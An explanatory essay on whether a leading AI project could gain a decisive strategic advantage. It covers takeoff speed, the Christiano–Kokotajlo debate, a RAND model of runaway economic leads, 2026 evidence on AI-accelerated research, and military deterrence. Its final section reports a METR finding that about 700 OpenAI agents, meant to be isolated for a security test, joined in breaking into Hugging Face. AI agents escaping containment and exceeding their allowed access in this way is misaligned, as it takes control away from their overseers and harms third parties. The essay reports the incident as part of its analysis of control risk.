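In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom compared the gap between the leading AI project and the next one with the length of the takeoff, the time AI needs to get from roughly human ability to superintelligence, which is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) summarises his chapter on decisive strategic advantage for an online reading group. Bostrom found that leaders in past technology races had been a few months to a few years ahead. If the takeoff lasts a week, a rival three months behind will not have begun its own when the leader finishes. If it lasts thirty years, the two go through it at almost the same time.

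A rival that starts its takeoff before the leader finishes may still end up far behind. Suppose an AI's ability doubles every month during the takeoff. A project three months behind has an eighth of the leader's ability throughout, and the absolute gap is largest when the leader reaches superintelligence.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, dissented in a note accompanying the summary. He argued that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and that it usually sells the technology because wider use makes it more valuable. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. The leading AI companies now have far larger budgets. By the same arithmetic, a company spending $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold gain, but it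 would have to achieve this before its rivals made similar gains.

KatjaGrace points out that even an AI more capable than the rest of humanity combined gives nobody a decisive advantage if many different parties control its copies. Control of a model on general sale is largely shared in this way, because rival firms and governments can all rent it.

### Thirty years squeezed into three

Christiano expected AI to bring something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects sharing in it. Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that even under these assumptions, a single project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, and he put the chance at 30 per cent or more.

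He used a lead of 30 years as his benchmark. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910. If progress becomes 10 times faster, three years bring as much change as 30 used to. If it becomes 100 times faster, that much change takes less than four months, and companies already have leads of that length.

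This measure is doubtful. A German army of 1939 would have needed more fuel and steel than the industry of 1910 could supply. In 2001 the United States invaded Afghanistan, where most of the serious weapons dated from the Soviet war of the 1980s. Its better weapons brought a quick victory but not lasting control, and when it left twenty years later, its enemies were back in power.

Kokotajlo also misapplied his conversion. He imagined a leader one year ahead whose lead narrows to six months during the acceleration, and equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At 10 to 100 times the industrial-era speed, six months equal 5 to 50 years. Such a lead would reach his 30-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

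Kokotajlo most wanted to answer the objection that no project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project publishes or hoards its discoveries, and can use all the public discoveries plus its own private ones. The project with the largest private hoard therefore knows the most, even though the rest of the world discovers far more in total. If knowing more also makes a project discover faster, the leading project's hoard grows faster than anyone else's. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little, since they depend on people and institutions that AI would not speed up tenfold.

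Christiano replied that a company that hoards its technology would fall behind companies that sell theirs, because the sellers can spend the income on more research and more chips. In an economy growing that fast, the hoarder's backers would soon be poor compared with the sellers' customers. Kokotajlo answered that investors already funded AI laboratories through years of losses, and that a government could tax the growing economy to pay for a secret project. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could.

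AI companies have since sold access to their models while keeping the designs secret. This combines the revenue Christiano described with the hoarding Kokotajlo imagined, though others can still copy some of the technology through distillation.

### The mistake in the argument

Kokotajlo later withdrew a central step of his argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for "decisive strategic advantage". He explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in calendar time. He compared two projects that share nothing to identical cars accelerating down a slip road, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car is still three seconds behind when they reach the motorway.

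Real projects also use other people's discoveries. Kokotajlo supposed that the leader makes 10 per cent of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research. This is like a strong wind pushing two cars, one ahead of the other. The distance between them grows slightly, but the second car is soon only a fraction of a second behind because both are moving so fast. A lead in calendar time therefore shrinks on its own when general progress speeds up. He concluded that if the leader produces only a small part of that progress, keeping a three-year lead through the acceleration would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

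He did not rule out the possibility. A famous leader attracts talent and investors, and large firms lobby for rules that slow newcomers. He also thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

A reader asked whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo replied that it might. If a war depends on which side has better weapons when it is fought, then the lead in ideas decides it, and that lead grows.

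### A four-month lead, worked through

Suppose two laboratories advance at the same speed, with one four months ahead. Suppose also that AI makes research ten times faster once it reaches a certain level of ability. The leader reaches that level four months before the follower, and in that time it makes as much progress as it used to make in 40 months.

The table shows what can happen next. The leader's margin is in months of progress at the old speed, and time starts when the leader accelerates.

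| What happens | Margin after 4 months | Margin after 8 months | Follower's lag after 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hoard everything and reach ten times the old speed | 40 | 40 | 4 months |
| Nine-tenths of the leader's new speed comes from public research | 4 | 4 | About 2 weeks |
| The follower steals the leader's system at month 4 and needs a month to put it to use | 40 | 10 | 1 month |
| A shortage of chips keeps half the work at its old speed for both | 7 | 7 | 4 months |
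| The follower has too few chips to exceed five times the old speed | 40 | 60 | 6 months, and rising |
| Research starts at ten times the old speed, which then doubles every 4 months | 58 | 115 | 4 months |

The chip shortage has a large effect because the slowest part of a job limits the speed of the whole job. If half the work is waiting for experiments to run, and AI does the other half ten times faster, the job takes 55 per cent as long, so the laboratory moves only 1.8 times faster. Even if AI did its half instantly, the speed would only double.

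Compounding gains widen the leader's margin in capability but not its lead in time, because the follower goes through the same acceleration four months later. If progress reaches a ceiling, the follower reaches it four months after the leader. Only a follower with too few chips falls further behind in time. To stay first for longer, the first developer therefore has to slow its rivals or keep better resources than they have.

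The margins look smaller against Kokotajlo's yardstick of 30 years, which is 360 months, or nine times the margin in the first row. To make 360 months of progress in four months, the leader would need to move at 90 times its old speed. If it started at ten times its old speed and doubled that every four months, its margin would reach 30 years about 15 months after it accelerated. The margins are also measured in months of AI research progress, and turning that progress into weapons or factories takes longer.

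### RAND's model of a runaway lead

In February 2026 RAND, an American policy research organisation, published *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a mathematical treatment of the same question for whole economies. The paper defines a decisive economic advantage as an early AI lead that widens by itself until nothing the follower can do restores the balance. The term concerns income and does not imply that the leader could conquer anyone.

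The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks several gaps between them. They are the gaps in the quality of their AI (x), in how widely their economies use it (z), in hardware such as chips and data centres (h), and in income (y), which follows from the others and from ordinary capital. Each gap is a logarithm, so a value of 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. After the initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

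change in x = λx·x + β·z

change in z = ρ·x + λz·z

change in h = μ·y + λh·h

When λ is negative, a gap shrinks on its own as the follower imitates and invests. At −0.14, it halves in about five years. The β, ρ and μ terms widen the gaps. The leader learns to make better AI from wider use (β), better AI gets more use (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). When the leader intends to use more AI than its hardware can run, a further term lowers z, and its learning then depends on its hardware.

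When hardware is plentiful, the lead can keep growing in two ways. The first is an intelligence explosion, in which λx is positive, so a lead in AI quality produces further gains in that lead. The second can happen even if λx and λz are both negative. If β × ρ is greater than λx × λz, the lead grows because use and quality reinforce each other faster than imitation erodes them.

In Sytsma's "development flywheel" case, β and ρ are both 0.9 and the λs are −0.2, so the product of β and ρ (0.81) exceeds the product of the λs (0.04) and the lead keeps growing. In his "scaling wall" case, where AI progress stalls, the products are 0.005 and 0.0625, and the lead fades. In his "stable gap" case they are 0.08 and 0.0225, so the lead would keep growing if hardware were plentiful, but a shortage of hardware holds it steady. A shortage does not protect the follower, however, if the leader spends enough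 of its extra income on hardware, because its larger stock of chips then becomes another advantage that the follower cannot match.

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values chosen at random from wide ranges. Each began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and covered 20 years. These are the results when investment responds quickly to differences in productivity:

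| Head start | Lead fades | Lead grows, but income gap stays under 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

In the simulations, the leader and follower either converge or the lead runs away, and the length of the head start hardly affects which happens. A longer head start mainly makes a runaway lead more extreme. In the runaway cases where the lead stayed under 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer than the follower after 20 years.

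These percentages depend almost entirely on λx, which nobody has measured, so they should not be read as the chance of a runaway lead. Sytsma drew λx from between −0.30 and 0.50 with equal probability, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the simulations, meaning that they assumed a lead in AI quality reinforces itself. Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. More than three-quarters of the simulations with a positive λx reached that gap, compared with only about one in twenty of the rest.

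The upper limit of 0.50 is also a guess, based on guesses that automated research would make AI software improve four times faster, that half of the improvement would matter for the quality of a bloc's AI, and that a quarter of the speed-up would survive imitation as a lasting gap. The model's simplest assumption, that the follower does not try harder as it falls further behind, may matter more. Stalin did try harder after Hiroshima, and Sytsma notes that adding such an effort to the model could turn a gap that grows forever into one that is very large but finite. He also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that it works reliably.

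Even with a positive λx, the gap took about ten years on average to reach 100-fold, and it took longer without one. Sytsma tested what a follower could achieve by acting once the leader was five times richer. A strong package of controls on the leader's chips and infrastructure prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of cases with one. Weaker action earlier often worked better than stronger action later. The 93 per cent figure is probably optimistic, because a follower seldom controls the leader's supply of chips.

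### Signs of acceleration in 2026

Evidence conflicts on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, the kind of bottleneck that turns a large gain on some tasks into a small one overall. The laboratory's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. The laboratory credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

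A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The News International reported the interview on 29 November in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The two statements can both be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory needs more and more help to keep the same pace, so AI could account for much of its progress even at a steady rate. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing gains too recent for the October figures to include. Both statements come from the company, but for now a steady measured rate is better evidence than a remark in an interview.

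The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, which Kokotajlo helped to write, drew a much stronger conclusion in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November. All the update's authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal. Before the update, even the author who expected such AI soonest had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. The authors put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

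Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. That estimate and DeepMind's report could both be right, since laboratories may differ. Such a difference would affect the length of leads more than a general acceleration would. If every laboratory speeds up by the same amount at the same stage, the lag stays the same, or shrinks if they share discoveries. It grows if one laboratory speeds up and the others cannot. Researchers found no clear growth in the lags they measured up to December 2026, but public scores would not yet have reflected a lead that a laboratory had gained internally that autumn.

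### Whether a leader could use its lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence would decide a war. He compares it to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition fought an Iraqi army of similar size whose weapons were 20 to 30 years behind. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks billions of automated scientists could make a similar advance in a few years, and robot factories could then produce the weapons in enormous numbers. If the takeoff to superintelligence were fast, a lead of a few months might be enough.

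Unlike Iraq, a country with nuclear weapons can threaten terrible damage even if it is losing a war. Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence could remove that threat by finding submarines, sending tiny drones to sabotage missiles, and shooting down whatever the enemy still launched. He cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, 99 per cent of which the defenders stopped. If the remaining three had carried nuclear warheads, they could have destroyed three cities. A leader would have to be almost certain that every part of an untested plan would work, because even a few surviving warheads could do that much damage.

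In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) identify two conditions for a decisive military advantage. Military ability must leap ahead too quickly for rivals to build similar systems and keep up, and the leap must defeat nuclear deterrence. They argue that anyone who expects both conditions to hold should also expect rivals to attack before the leader finishes. A country could race without a serious risk of war only if it kept the project secret, or if its rivals did not understand the stakes or thought they could win. But a project that needs enormous data centres is hard to hide, and if rivals think they can win, the race must be close, so the country's own victory is uncertain.

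Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether any single step in ability would be decisive. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every mental task.) An army with AI thirty steps along might overwhelm one at fifteen, but have little advantage over one at twenty-nine. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software. A better design would give no advantage until factories had built it in large numbers. Aschenbrenner expects robots to solve that problem, but people would first have to build the robots, and rivals would be catching up in the meantime.

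Rivals could also steal the model. One widely used scale has five levels of security, and only the highest can stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. People generally place AI companies at level two or three, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months. Aschenbrenner expects China to steal the key algorithms or the weights unless American laboratories tighten their security. A thief would still need chips and skilled staff to run stolen weights, so theft helps a strong rival most.

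A rival that could not catch up might try sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes making this an explicit system of deterrence, called mutual assured AI malfunction. If any state moved towards sole control of superintelligence, the others would disable its project, first by covert sabotage or cyberattack and as a last resort by bombing data centres. Very large data centres are hard to hide, whereas American planners in the 1940s did not know where the Soviet atomic plants were.

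Such threats could hold back the largest projects for a while, but researchers would keep finding more efficient algorithms and designing better chips, and might eventually no longer need a large data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this objection and also fear that a strike could lead to a wider war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

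In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a way for the United States to live with a rival's lead. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against new AI-enabled weapons. They take the idea from the Cold War, when each superpower protected enough of its missiles to survive a surprise attack, so neither gained much by striking first. This steadied the nuclear rivalry. The strategy does not try to win the AI race or slow it down. If it worked, being second would be less frightening, and governments would have less reason to take risks to be first.

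Whether governments race depends partly on how valuable first place seems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with a table of payoffs for two countries, in which only the order of the numbers matters. In the view they oppose, each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then better whatever the other country does. They lower the 4 to 3, because first place may not bring domination, and the 2 to 1, because of the danger of a race. A country then gains nothing by racing if the other holds back, but it still does better to race if it expects the other to, so each needs some assurance that the other won't.

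### Keeping control of the system itself

All these arguments about using a lead assume that the leader controls its own AI. A first developer that lost control of a highly capable system would have no strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the conditions most likely to produce a large lead also carry the greatest risk of losing control, since an intelligence explosion would leave people little time to test each new system before it helped to build the next. In August 2026 a METR investigation found that some 700 OpenAI agents had joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the month before. OpenAI was supposed to have isolated the agents for a security test.

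Aschenbrenner sees this danger too, and it is one of his main reasons for wanting a long lead. He argues that a country two years ahead could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make its systems safe, but a country two months ahead could not. He also wants the United States to use its lead to impose safety norms on everyone else, as he says it did with nuclear weapons, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty came long after the American monopoly had ended. His reasoning about safety is sound if such a lead is available. But in the worked example, a laboratory four months ahead that stopped for the six months he describes would restart two months behind, unless its rivals also stopped.
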